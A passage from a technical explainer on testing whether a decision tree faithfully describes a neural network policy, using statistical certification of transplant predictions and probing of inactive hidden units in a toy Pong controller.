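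A tester could use the same method to estimate whether a network still uses the mechanism that a tree describes. For any single state, running both policies shows directly whether they agree. The internal check could add a reason to expect agreement in similar, untested states, but it is still a prediction and can be wrong. Friedman and colleagues built simplified versions of Transformers from the original networks' internals, and these versions diverged from the originals on new inputs.

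A tester can certify the tree's predictions about transplants separately. If the tester draws 299 independent pairs of ordinary states and the tree predicts every transplant correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that the tree would fail on at most 1% of such transplants. Extending this to a broken sensor requires assuming that the network computes the same internal values when the sensor is broken, which the transplants don't test. Internal evidence widens a certificate about actions only when it supports a proof, as when the on-off patterns of ReLU units yield an exact tree. Otherwise, it makes agreement between the tree and the network more or less plausible and suggests where to test.

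Hidden units that stay at zero in ordinary play are a good place to start. Suppose every sampled state of the toy Pong controller had the ball level with the paddle or above it. The second hidden unit would always be zero, and a tree fitted to those states would have no branch for moving down. Setting the unit to 5 in a state where the controller normally keeps the paddle still would make the controller move the paddle down. This doesn't establish that a real state could activate the unit, but a search would soon find one that does, with the paddle well above the ball. Running the controller and the tree in that state would show that they disagree.
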